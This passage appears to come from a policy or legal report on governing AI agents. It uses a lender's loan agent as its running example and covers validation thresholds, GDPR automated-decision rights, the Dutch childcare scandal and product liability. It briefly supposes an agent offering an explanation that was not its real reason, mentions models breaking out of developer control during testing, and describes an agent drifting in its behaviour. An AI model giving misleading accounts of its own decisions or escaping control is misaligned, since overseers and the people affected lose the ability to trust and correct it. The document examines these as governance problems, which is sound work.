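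### When the record stops counting

The rule of three applies to future cases only if they resemble past ones and the system stays the same. A new version of the model may be better on average and still fail on cases the old one handled well, so the 500 clean cases are evidence only about the old version. The lender could rerun old applications through the new version to see which decisions change, but it would still need another period of close review to catch mistakes that the old files don't reveal.

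New kinds of patient cause the same problem even when the software doesn't change. Suppose only ten of the first 500 patients have dark skin. Even if the system treats all ten safely, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe treatment for that group is about 26%, however good the overall record is. A lender faces the same problem if it tests its agent on salaried applicants and then opens it to freelancers.

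Another Utah pilot takes this into account. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the programme, explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs in that class on its own. A good record with blood pressure drugs therefore doesn't allow it to renew antidepressants without a physician's check. If all 250 renewals in a class are correct, the bound on its error rate for that class is 1.2%.

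Errors may not be independent, either. If the acne system misreads photographs from one model of phone, 100 patients who all use other phones provide no evidence about that fault. Behavioural drift adds to the difficulty with the loan agent, which may behave differently by the 500th application than it did on the first.

Sampling is supposed to catch such changes, but it is much weaker than full review. Suppose the acne system issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and a new fault affects 1% of them. A random sample of 100 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten bad prescriptions, while a full review would include all ten. An organisation therefore needs to decide in advance what will send the system back to closer supervision, such as a model update, a new customer group or a single serious error. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026)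 similarly proposes that hospitals withhold, downgrade or suspend an AI system's powers when the conditions that justified them no longer hold.

### The missing measures

Engin says the framework's most significant limitation is its lack of long-term validation. Nobody has tracked real deployments over several years to see whether the thresholds predict where governance fails. There are also no validated measures of authority, autonomy and accountability, so two auditors could place the same loan agent at different points and have no way to resolve the disagreement.

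Officers may rarely overrule the agent only because they are too busy to check, so the rate at which they do so can be a misleading measure of its authority. A better test is to have officers judge 100 files before and after they see the agent's recommendations. If they first disagree with the agent on 20 and then switch to its answer on 18, the agent in practice has most of the authority over disputed cases. Later repayments could partly show whether the officers were right to switch. One lender could run this test cheaply, but it wouldn't give regulators a common scale for lending, medicine and policing.

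People who agree on what to measure may still disagree on what score is good enough. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said "We don't know the answer". In April, Utah's medical licensing board recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, partly because it believes that renewing a prescription requires a clinician to reassess the patient, an objection that no accuracy figure would answer. By November, the pilot was still in its initial phase, with a practitioner authorising every request.

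### Clear lines from continuous scales

A finding that an agent was fairly far along a continuum of authority does little to help a court decide whether a lender broke the law. Firms also need to know their duties before they build a product.

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) reply that clear categories can rest on continuous measurements. Doctors calculate body mass index from height and weight, then use cut-offs of 25 and 30 to define "overweight" and "obese". Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale, then approve or reject them using a cut-off that they adjust with the economy and their appetite for risk. Engin and Hand would keep categories for AI but adjust the boundaries as systems change. They recognise that moving the boundaries too often would cause confusion, and compare this to a statistical model that reacts to noise.

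Utah is now trying to set such a line in law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state's AI office posted on 24 November. The draft sorts clinical AI into three classes. Assistive systems take no clinical action until a clinician decides, directive systems act before review under an approved written protocol, and integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe without meaningful review. The last two could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state, as the acne pilot does.

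The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, with authority to change or reject it. Checking only a sample, or checking afterwards, doesn't count. By that definition, the acne pilot has meaningful review only for its first 100 patients. If lending law had the same test, the officer who reads a log each morning would fail it.

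Liu and Liu draw a similar boundary but apply it to each action separately. Their five grades run from giving information to managing care adaptively, and the crucial step is from actions that a person authorises case by case to actions that the system can take within set bounds without such approval. Under this scheme, the lender's agent could explain early repayment, recommend a limit and send a payment under three different grades. This is more practical than giving the whole system one label. Liu and Liu say researchers still have to test whether independent assessors would assign the same grades.

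Defenders can also point out that fixed categories still require measurement, although they can make the judgement involved hard to see. The AI Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for a person's assessment. To apply that exemption, someone has to judge how much the material influences the decision, which means estimating the system's authority. Under Utah's draft, review doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs or too little time, so someone has to decide where those limits lie.

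This meets the demand for clear lines well, but it only partly addresses the lack of measures. Body mass index works as a legal or medical boundary because anyone with a scale and a tape measure gets nearly the same result. Until decision authority can be measured with similar consistency, legislators will do better to base rules on observable events, such as whether a person approved a payment before it left the account.

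### Manufactured trust

A firm can raise trust without making its system more trustworthy. It can give the loan agent a warm voice, have it explain every limit confidently, or display a badge from a scheme that tests very little. Customers would then report more trust while the error rate stayed the same. This is a particular danger for Engin's approach, which treats public confidence as part of what makes a system useful. Engin answers that only warranted trust counts, but judging whether trust is warranted requires measures of trustworthiness that the framework still lacks.

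The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from suggesting in its advertising that the state endorses its technology, and states that the agreement is not an endorsement. These terms matter because patients could easily take "authorised by the state" to mean that officials had found the system safe, when they had only allowed a trial to find out whether it was.

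The independence of the evidence also matters. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations, but its chief medical adviser is one of the physicians overseeing the pilot. He may be scrupulous, but he has an interest in the outcome. The results would justify much more trust if the physicians had no tie to the company and some of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice. The lender could likewise have staff outside the lending team review the samples of its agent's work.

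Acne patients choose to use the app, give informed consent and can message a physician, but an applicant who needs a loan may have no real choice about whether an agent assesses her. Even if the lender's staff trust the agent exactly as much as it deserves, some of its decisions will be wrong, and their well-judged trust does not give her a way to challenge a £2,000 limit.

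## Rights of people affected by automated decisions

Rights-based governance starts from the individual and holds that some treatment of a person is wrong even if people are better off overall. It also holds that people must be able to contest decisions that seriously affect them. For example, an applicant may ask a lender for £5,000, and its AI loan agent may give her £2,000. The lender may know exactly how often the agent makes mistakes, but that error rate doesn't explain why she got less than she asked for or identify who can review her case.

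Suppose a lender's AI agent wrongly refuses 3% of creditworthy applicants, while the loan officers it replaced wrongly refused 5%. Someone who weighs only costs and benefits would call that progress. A defender of rights can welcome it too, but would add that the lender still owes the applicants it wrongly refuses an explanation and a review of the decision.

### Origins in human rights and administrative law

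Immanuel Kant argued that people have dignity because they can reason. *Between Duty and Discipline* (Hasib and Eko, 2026) treats this idea as the foundation of modern human rights theory. In the 1970s the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called rights "trumps", because a person with a right can resist a policy that would benefit everyone else. The 1950 European Convention on Human Rights protects private life and requires an effective remedy when a state violates a right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds a separate right to the protection of personal data.

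The procedures that protect people affected by automated decisions come from administrative law, which governs how officials use their power. Officials generally have to hear a person before deciding against them and give reasons for the decision, which a court can review. Private firms traditionally had no such duties, so a bank manager could turn down a customer without saying why. France narrowed this difference in 1978, when it barred administrative and private decisions that judged a person's behaviour solely on an automated profile. The EU adopted a similar rule in 1995. The current version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

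### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision about a person if it is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect on her or affects her in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank's automated choice of which advertisement to show her would usually fall outside the article because the effect is too small.

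An organisation may make such a decision only if one of three exceptions applies:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her interests
- she has given explicit consent

If an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

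Human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test in 2023 to a case brought by four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that Uber failed to prove meaningful human intervention for three of the four. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Reviewers with both might still have missed the errors.

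### When a credit score is a decision

In many loan applications, one company calculates a score and another uses it to decide whether to lend. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency how it had calculated her score, and it described the method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision.

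The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise the law would have a gap, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person never invokes it.

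Under the ruling, the step that largely settles the outcome counts as the decision. If a lender refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score, the agency has in effect decided. The answer is much less clear if the lender refuses 60 of them after looking at their income and rent, because the Court set no threshold for how strongly a lender must rely on the score.

### What an organisation must explain

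Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what this means in a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found the customer insufficiently creditworthy.

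According to the Court, the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a form the person can understand. A complex formula isn't enough, nor is a detailed account of every step. It may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the applicant that with the same income and punctual payslips, her limit would have been £5,000. If a firm claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

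An explanation like this is useful because it gives the applicant something to dispute. She can reply that her employer issues payslips late, which is not evidence of whether she repays her debts.

### Additions in the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, even if a person makes the final choice. The affected person can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to such an explanation.

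Under Article 27, public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or price life and health insurance must assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The lender would have to describe how it will use the agent, which groups the agent may affect and how it could harm them, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The lender must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results. This could lead someone to think about applicants with irregular paperwork before the agent handles their applications. Because Article 27 is a high-risk duty, it won't apply to credit systems until December 2027. Applicants probably can't use Article 86 before then either, since it depends on the same high-risk class.

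The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU and the UK signed it. Where an AI system significantly affects human rights, the convention calls for people to get enough information to contest decisions the system makes or substantially informs, and an effective way to complain. It binds only the parties that ratify it, and its main duties concern public authorities and firms acting for them. Each party may either apply the same duties to other private firms or take other suitable measures. A loan applicant is therefore more likely to benefit from the convention through national law than by citing it against a lender.

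### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

The European Commission proposed a package of changes to EU data law on 19 November 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). The package, which is separate from the regulation that delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties, would reword Article 22 of the GDPR to specify when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

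The proposal's most practical change would let a firm rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, if a person could decide just as effectively, that can count against the firm's claim that automation was necessary. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases and concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position against the drivers whose accounts it deactivated.

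EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported in March 2026 that member states' first compromise text had dropped the proposed change to Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, appears to restore the wording that a person has a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, while keeping the looser contract exception. The rights to human intervention and to contest a decision would stay. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and may have altered the May wording before then. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament's position in February. Negotiations between Parliament and member states can then begin, and in the meantime the existing Article 22 still applies.

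The UK has already replaced its version of Article 22 with new provisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, in force since February 2026. They allow most automated decisions with significant effects on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, with one minor exception. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data. Firms must tell people about the decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which writes the test from cases like Uber's into law.

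British law now relies much more on what happens after a decision than on limiting who may automate it. Defenders of this approach can point out that a lender no longer has to argue over whether automation was necessary before offering a quick loan. But more now depends on the applicant, who has to notice a problem and then use her rights.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by the risk that they were wrong. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The highest-scoring applications went to officials for checking, but the model didn't show the officials why a score was high.

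Officials demanded money back from tens of thousands of parents, many of whom had made small mistakes or none at all. A missing signature or an unpaid part of the childcare fee could mean repaying a whole year's benefit, often thousands of euros. The authority refused payment plans to parents it labelled fraudulent. Families lost homes and jobs. The model helped choose whom officials investigated, but it didn't cause all of this harm, because the authority also ran separate fraud investigations and applied the repayment rules very harshly.

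Reed and colleagues report that the Dutch tax authority defended itself by saying that no human had personally decided to discriminate and that the problem lay in a poorly understood AI model. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this defence, holding that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output is responsible for the result. Reed and colleagues say a parliamentary inquiry took the same view in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned in January 2021, and that December the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

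The regulator's reasoning is sound, because the discrimination didn't depend on anyone's intention. The authority chose to score people, allowed nationality as an input and acted on the scores. If an organisation could defend itself by blaming the model, it could escape the law by avoiding understanding its own system. Reed and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI agents. Under the GDPR, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. They argue that a controller that lets an agent choose how to use data has itself decided how the data is used, so it can't separate the agent's actions from its own.

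The affair also shows how little Article 22 may help. An official looked at each selected file, so the authority could argue that the decisions weren't solely automated. The regulator relied instead on the general duties to process data lawfully and fairly, which apply whether or not a person is involved. Parents had the right to appeal, but the highest administrative court supported the authority's strict reading of the repayment rules until October 2019. Journalists, members of parliament and a few persistent lawyers did much to expose the scandal.

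### What the loan applicant can demand

An applicant's rights depend on whether she lives in the UK or the EU, as well as on what the agent does:

| Situation | EU applicant | UK applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends £2,000 and an officer properly reviews the file | Access to her data; from December 2027, probably an explanation under Article 86 | Access to her data |
| The officer approves whatever the agent recommends | Probably the full Article 22 rights | Probably the full rights under the 2025 Act |
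| The agent sets the limit and pays out | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest, if an exception allows the decision at all | An explanation, human intervention and a chance to contest |

This lender can't easily rely on the EU contract exception, which requires automation to be necessary, because its officers were making the same decisions before the agent took over. It could ask for explicit consent, but consent must be free, so applicants would need a real alternative, such as a decision by an officer on similar terms. The EU proposal would remove most of the lender's difficulty with the contract exception.

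A refusal clearly has a significant effect, but a lower limit may not. Someone who asked for £5,000 probably isn't significantly affected by a £4,900 limit, but a £2,000 limit may stop her from replacing the car she needs for work. The lender would be wise to offer the same review to everyone who gets less than they asked for, since it can't tell from a file how much the difference matters.

For the review to be meaningful, the lender needs to keep the documents the agent used and the version of the agent that made the decision, and to have an officer who can change the limit. These are ordinary engineering and staffing requirements, much cheaper to build in at the start than to add after the first complaint.

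### Locating the decision

The rights in Article 22 of the GDPR apply to decisions, but an AI agent may affect someone through dozens of small actions, none of which looks like a decision. Suppose a lender's agent detects that a freelancer's income varies. It requests another bank statement, then a letter from her accountant, and moves her file to a slower queue. After three weeks she gives up and borrows elsewhere at a higher rate. The lender's records show an incomplete application and no refusal, so if she asks which decision harmed her, the lender can truthfully say that it never made a decision about her loan.

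The SCHUFA ruling helps when one early step largely settles the outcome. If the agent labels her income "irregular" at step 12 and almost everyone with that label gets less money or gives up, a court could treat the label as the decision. The ruling is harder to apply if 20 steps each make a small difference, because removing any one of them might leave the result unchanged, even though together they produced it.

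It would be better to start with the outcome and treat everything the agent did leading up to it as part of one decision. An applicant who withdrew after repeated requests could then contest the whole process. The lender could also record in advance which events count as decisions, including a long delay or a third request for documents. Courts haven't yet settled whether Article 22 requires this, and a very broad reading would be impractical if it created a formal right of appeal against every request for a payslip. Limiting the right to outcomes that seriously affect someone, as Article 22 already does, would exclude most trivial steps.

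### Explanations that may be untrue

When the applicant asks why she got £2,000, the firm's easiest response is to ask the agent. The agent might write that her spending was high compared with her income, whether or not that was the real reason. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling requires an account of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied, so a plausible explanation that the agent wrote afterwards shouldn't be enough.

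The lender can test the agent's explanation by changing one fact and rerunning the application many times, since the agent's answers vary. Suppose the lender runs her original file 20 times and gets a limit of £2,000 or less in 17 of them. It then changes only the dates on her payslips so that they look punctual, and the low limit appears in 4 of 20 runs. That is good evidence that the dates mattered, even if the agent gave her spending as the reason. If lowering her recorded spending makes no difference, the agent's explanation was probably wrong.

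The agent may have learned from other cases since it decided, so the lender needs to run these tests on the saved version, including its memory. The tests can also miss facts that matter only in combination. But they give the applicant what the Court described, an account of how different data would have changed the result, and they don't require anyone to understand how the model works internally.

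### People affected by someone else's agent

Suppose a customer asks her personal agent to apply for a loan. As proof of income, the agent forwards a year of her emails, including messages from her brother about his debts. The lender's agent stores them. When her brother applies for a loan a few months later, the lender's agent gives him a lower limit.

The brother never used his sister's agent and doesn't know what it sent. The GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household activities, so his sister probably has no duties towards him under it. It does cover the lender, which must have a lawful reason to use his emails and must disclose them if he asks for his data, though he would have to suspect something before he thought to ask. The company that supplies the personal agent may have duties too, since the household exception doesn't extend to firms that provide the means for such activities.

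The exception makes sense for traditional private life. If a woman asks a friend whether her brother is good with money, the law should not give him a right of reply. The exception makes less sense when the same company's agent advises thousands of people against lending to him or renting him a flat. The harm begins to resemble that of a bad credit score, but there may be no single organisation from which he can demand a correction. The inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend would cover him only if the provider included people who merely appear in someone else's documents.

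### Harms visible only across a group

The agent's habit of giving lower limits to people with late payslips is easy to miss in any one case. Suppose 30% of applicants with punctual payslips get less than they asked for, compared with 45% of those with late ones, and the groups are otherwise alike. If lateness never helps anyone, it made the difference for 15 of the 45 people in every 100 with late payslips who got less:

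(45 − 30) / 45 ≈ 33%

When an applicant with a late payslip gets a low limit, the chance that lateness was the reason is, on these figures alone, only about one in three. She would struggle to prove her case from the group figures even if she had them. The lender, which has thousands of files, could find the gap in an afternoon.

Individual explanations could reveal the cause to some people, but not how many others it affected. If the lender corrects the limit of everyone who complains but doesn't change the agent, the pattern continues. Discrimination law can address group effects, but mainly for protected characteristics such as sex and ethnicity. Having an employer with a slow payroll office is not a protected characteristic, although it could overlap with one.

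### Who can enforce the rights

Critics say these rights leave too much of the work of correcting errors to the people with the least information. Suppose the agent wrongly gives 10,000 people low limits. If 2% of them ask for an explanation and half of those successfully contest the decision, only 100 of the 10,000 get a correction. The people who complain may also be those with the most time and confidence.

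The Uber cases support this criticism. Turki describes a related case in which six drivers used their right of access to ask how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. They won in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, but had to go to court for information the company already held. The Commission's proposal could make such information harder to get by letting firms resist requests that serve another purpose, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Ponce Del Castillo points out that a worker who has been monitored unlawfully may lack the evidence to show it.

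Defenders of these rights reply that individuals don't have to act alone. A data protection authority can investigate without a complaint, order a firm to stop processing data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the GDPR, people can ask a non-profit to represent them, and some countries allow non-profits to act without being asked. A union supported the Uber drivers. A successful case can also help people who never complained. The dispute over a €10 phone contract, for example, produced a rule that applies to every credit assessor in the EU.

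This is a good answer to the claim that rights are useless unless everyone exercises them, but it doesn't make enforcement quick. The Dutch regulator imposed its fine about eight years after the tax authority began to use the model, and by then many families had lost years to debt. Representative bodies also need evidence to choose their cases, so restrictions on access to data would weaken them as well as individuals. Lenders could reduce the burden considerably by sending an explanation with every reduced limit and publishing how many people successfully contest their limits.

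The other criticism is that rights are too vague to guide engineers. A duty to respect human dignity, for example, doesn't specify what data a system should store. But the procedural rights are concrete enough, since an engineer can build a button that sends a case to an officer and can store the files the officer will need. The criticism is stronger for fairness and privacy. No right specifies how large a gap between two groups is acceptable, or whether a slightly more accurate forecast justifies reading another six months of bank statements. Courts answer such questions one case at a time and often years later, so engineers will still need standards and guidance from regulators.

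### Rights and the single market

The AI Act promises a high level of protection for fundamental rights, but its main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to help the single market function. Hasib and Eko argue that relying on this article puts market standardisation above rights. In their view, the Act uses the Kantian language of dignity and autonomy but mostly works by classifying systems, monitoring them and estimating risks statistically. They want more democratic participation in decisions about AI, which they say technical compliance can't replace.

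The design of the high-risk rules gives this argument some support. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks, including risks to fundamental rights, until the remaining risk is acceptable. This approach makes sense for a lift that might break down but is an odd fit for rights, because an applicant who suffers discrimination doesn't lose her claim if the provider kept such cases below 1%. Firms also owe most of their duties under the Act to authorities, and the people affected have little say in the standards that define compliance.

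But a market legal basis doesn't determine what a law contains. The EU's 1995 data protection directive had the same kind of legal basis, and it included the direct predecessor of Article 22. Hasib and Eko also cite the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which contained neither Article 27 nor Article 86. The final Act contains both, and it bans practices such as social scoring even if the provider can show a low error rate.

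The Act therefore protects rights mostly by regulating firms, and only occasionally gives affected people rights they can exercise themselves. The loan applicant can use it to demand an explanation and to complain to a market surveillance authority. If she wants a person to reconsider her £2,000 limit, she has to rely on data protection law, and if the limit has cost her money, she may need liability law.

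## Liability and the law of agency

An applicant may lose money before an officer corrects a loan limit that was too low. She might borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, or miss work because she can't replace her car. Under liability law, a court can order someone to compensate her. People who want to govern AI mainly through liability would let firms decide how to build and use agents, then make them pay for the resulting harm.

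Liability rules come mostly from tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract, such as careless driving. An economic case for them developed in the 1960s and 1970s, when the American scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. A firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, even if no regulator has thought of the danger.

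### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a victim gets compensation only if the other side was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand, in a case about a barge that had broken loose in New York harbour, expressed carelessness as a comparison. A party is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of the loss (P) multiplied by its size (L):

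B < P × L

Suppose the loan agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a £2 million loss, and a safeguard that would remove the risk costs £50,000 a year. The expected loss is £20,000 a year, less than the safeguard costs, so the lender isn't negligent if it does without the safeguard, and the victims bear any loss. If the safeguard cost £10,000 a year, the lender would be negligent to omit it and would owe the victims the full £2 million. English judges weigh the same factors, though rarely with figures.

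Under strict liability, the lender pays for the harm however careful it was. It still won't buy the £50,000 safeguard, because compensation averages only £20,000 a year. But having to pay that £20,000 may affect whether it uses the agent at all. If the agent adds £15,000 a year to its profits, the lender will keep it under negligence and drop it under strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell made the general point in 1980 that negligence mostly affects how carefully people do something, while strict liability also affects how much of it they do.

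Strict liability also rewards a lender for finding a cheap safeguard that no court would have known to demand. This argument is strong for AI agents because engineers have yet to invent many of the useful precautions. But the lender would pay for all the harm without collecting all the benefit. If faster decisions saved applicants £30,000 a year that the lender couldn't charge them for, strict liability might lead the lender to abandon an agent that does more good than harm.

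### When nobody could have foreseen the harm

Hand's test requires a value for P, the probability of harm, and perhaps nobody has one for an agent that chooses its own methods. Negligence law doesn't require a firm to guard against what a reasonable firm couldn't have foreseen. If the lender had no reason to suspect that its agent would give lower limits to people with late payslips, it wasn't careless in allowing it. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who argues that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. The victim must also prove that the carelessness caused her loss, which is difficult if the agent might have given a different answer on another day.

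The lender's liability depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a 1963 Scottish case, workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion that nobody could have predicted burned him badly. The House of Lords still allowed his claim, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even if the explosion wasn't. By the same reasoning, the lender might only have had to foresee that its agent would treat some harmless fact as a sign of bad credit. Researchers have published examples of such errors for years. The excuse that an error was unforeseeable should therefore weaken as agents' failures become better known.

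English law rarely allows a negligence claim for purely financial loss, meaning loss that doesn't follow from an injury or damage to property. A lender generally owes no duty of care to someone it turns down, so the applicant's claim would probably fail before the court reached the question of foresight. One important exception covers false statements on which someone reasonably relies.

### Two early cases

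In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a case about a false statement by the airline's website chatbot. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares. It said that a customer could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline didn't give the discount after travel, as stated on another page of its website.

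Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, as the loan agent did at its first stage. But a firm that wants to blame its software for a payment would have to explain why its responsibility for the information the software gives should not extend to payments.

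Derek Mobley sued the software supplier Workday after employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs, saying they had used its software to screen applicants. In July 2024 a federal court in California let his discrimination claim proceed on the theory that Workday itself, rather than its software, had acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of candidates to the company. The court didn't decide whether Workday had discriminated. A rejected loan applicant might make a similar argument against the firm that supplied the lender's software agent.

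### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU is about to extend a form of strict liability to AI. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

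Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or in the cloud. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the September 2024 text of the same law, treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. The software firm is therefore the loan agent's manufacturer. The model company can also be liable if its model is a defective component. The lender counts as a manufacturer if it puts its own name on the agent, builds one for its own use, or substantially modifies it outside the software firm's control.

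A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning, its foreseeable interaction with other products, and foreseeable misuse. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so the software firm can't protect itself with a long list of things the agent might do wrong. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

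The preamble would also let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This could be very useful for software, because thousands of customers may use identical copies. It is less useful for agents that learn separately, since copies that start out identical may later behave differently.

### Proving a defect

Most victims can't inspect the software that harmed them, so a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can require the disclosure to be in an understandable form if necessary, and it must protect trade secrets.

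The court must presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of damage the claimant suffered
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, courts can presume a product defective if it lacks the logs that safety law requires. Once the AI Act's logging duties apply, missing records could therefore put the provider of a high-risk system at a disadvantage in court.

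Another presumption applies to technically difficult cases. If a claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the damage, even after disclosure, she has to show only that the defect or link is likely. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the same error occurs when someone else's component is at fault.

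### The manufacturer's defences

Manufacturers can usually escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product reached the market, but not if it comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within their control. The software firm has that control as long as it can supply updates to the loan agent, so it would struggle to argue that the agent was safe when sold and went wrong later.

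The most contentious defence concerns scientific knowledge. A manufacturer isn't liable if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the manufacturer controlled the product. The firm's own knowledge doesn't matter, so if researchers have shown that agents with memory can pick up misleading patterns, the software firm can't rely on never having read the research. A court will have to decide whether "the defect" means the exact pattern that the agent developed or its general tendency to develop such patterns. The preamble's sentence on unexpected behaviour favours the second reading, under which the defence would rarely succeed. Countries may also remove this defence for particular kinds of product.

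The model company can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the design of the product that the software firm built the model into. When several firms are liable, the victim can claim full compensation from any of them, and the firms then divide the cost among themselves. None of them can limit its liability to her by contract. She has three years to sue once she knows of the damage, the defect and the firm responsible, and normally loses her claim ten years after the product reached the market. If continuous learning substantially modifies an AI system, it legally counts as a new product and the ten years start again.

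This year's break-ins during model testing also raise the question of when a manufacturer is exempt from liability. The legal scholar Gianmarco Gori told Soares that a manufacturer might argue that its product left its control against the company's wishes, and asked whether "I didn't want this to happen" should be enough. The preamble describes that exemption as applying when another person caused the product to leave the manufacturer's control, and an AI model isn't a person. But a developer may be able to argue more simply that it never put the model on the market or into service.

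### Losses that the directive excludes

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim doesn't use for work. It excludes claims based only on financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy. It therefore doesn't cover a £2,000 limit caused by late payslips or a loan that the customer can't afford, unless the decision also causes harm that the directive covers, as it could if pressure over the debt made her clinically depressed.

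In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have helped with such losses. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and presume a causal link in some negligence claims, for any kind of loss that national law covered. The Commission announced in 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. In *Beyond Personhood*, Baeyaert (2025) attributes this to a lack of agreement among member states and to resistance from companies worried about innovation and lawsuits. The withdrawal most hurt victims like the loan applicant, whose harm is not physical.

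She may still have a claim under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR gives compensation to anyone who suffers financial or other damage because an organisation broke the regulation, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that the organisation must prove it wasn't at fault. This reverses the hardest part of a negligence claim. UK law has a similar right. The likely claims differ a good deal with what the agent has done:

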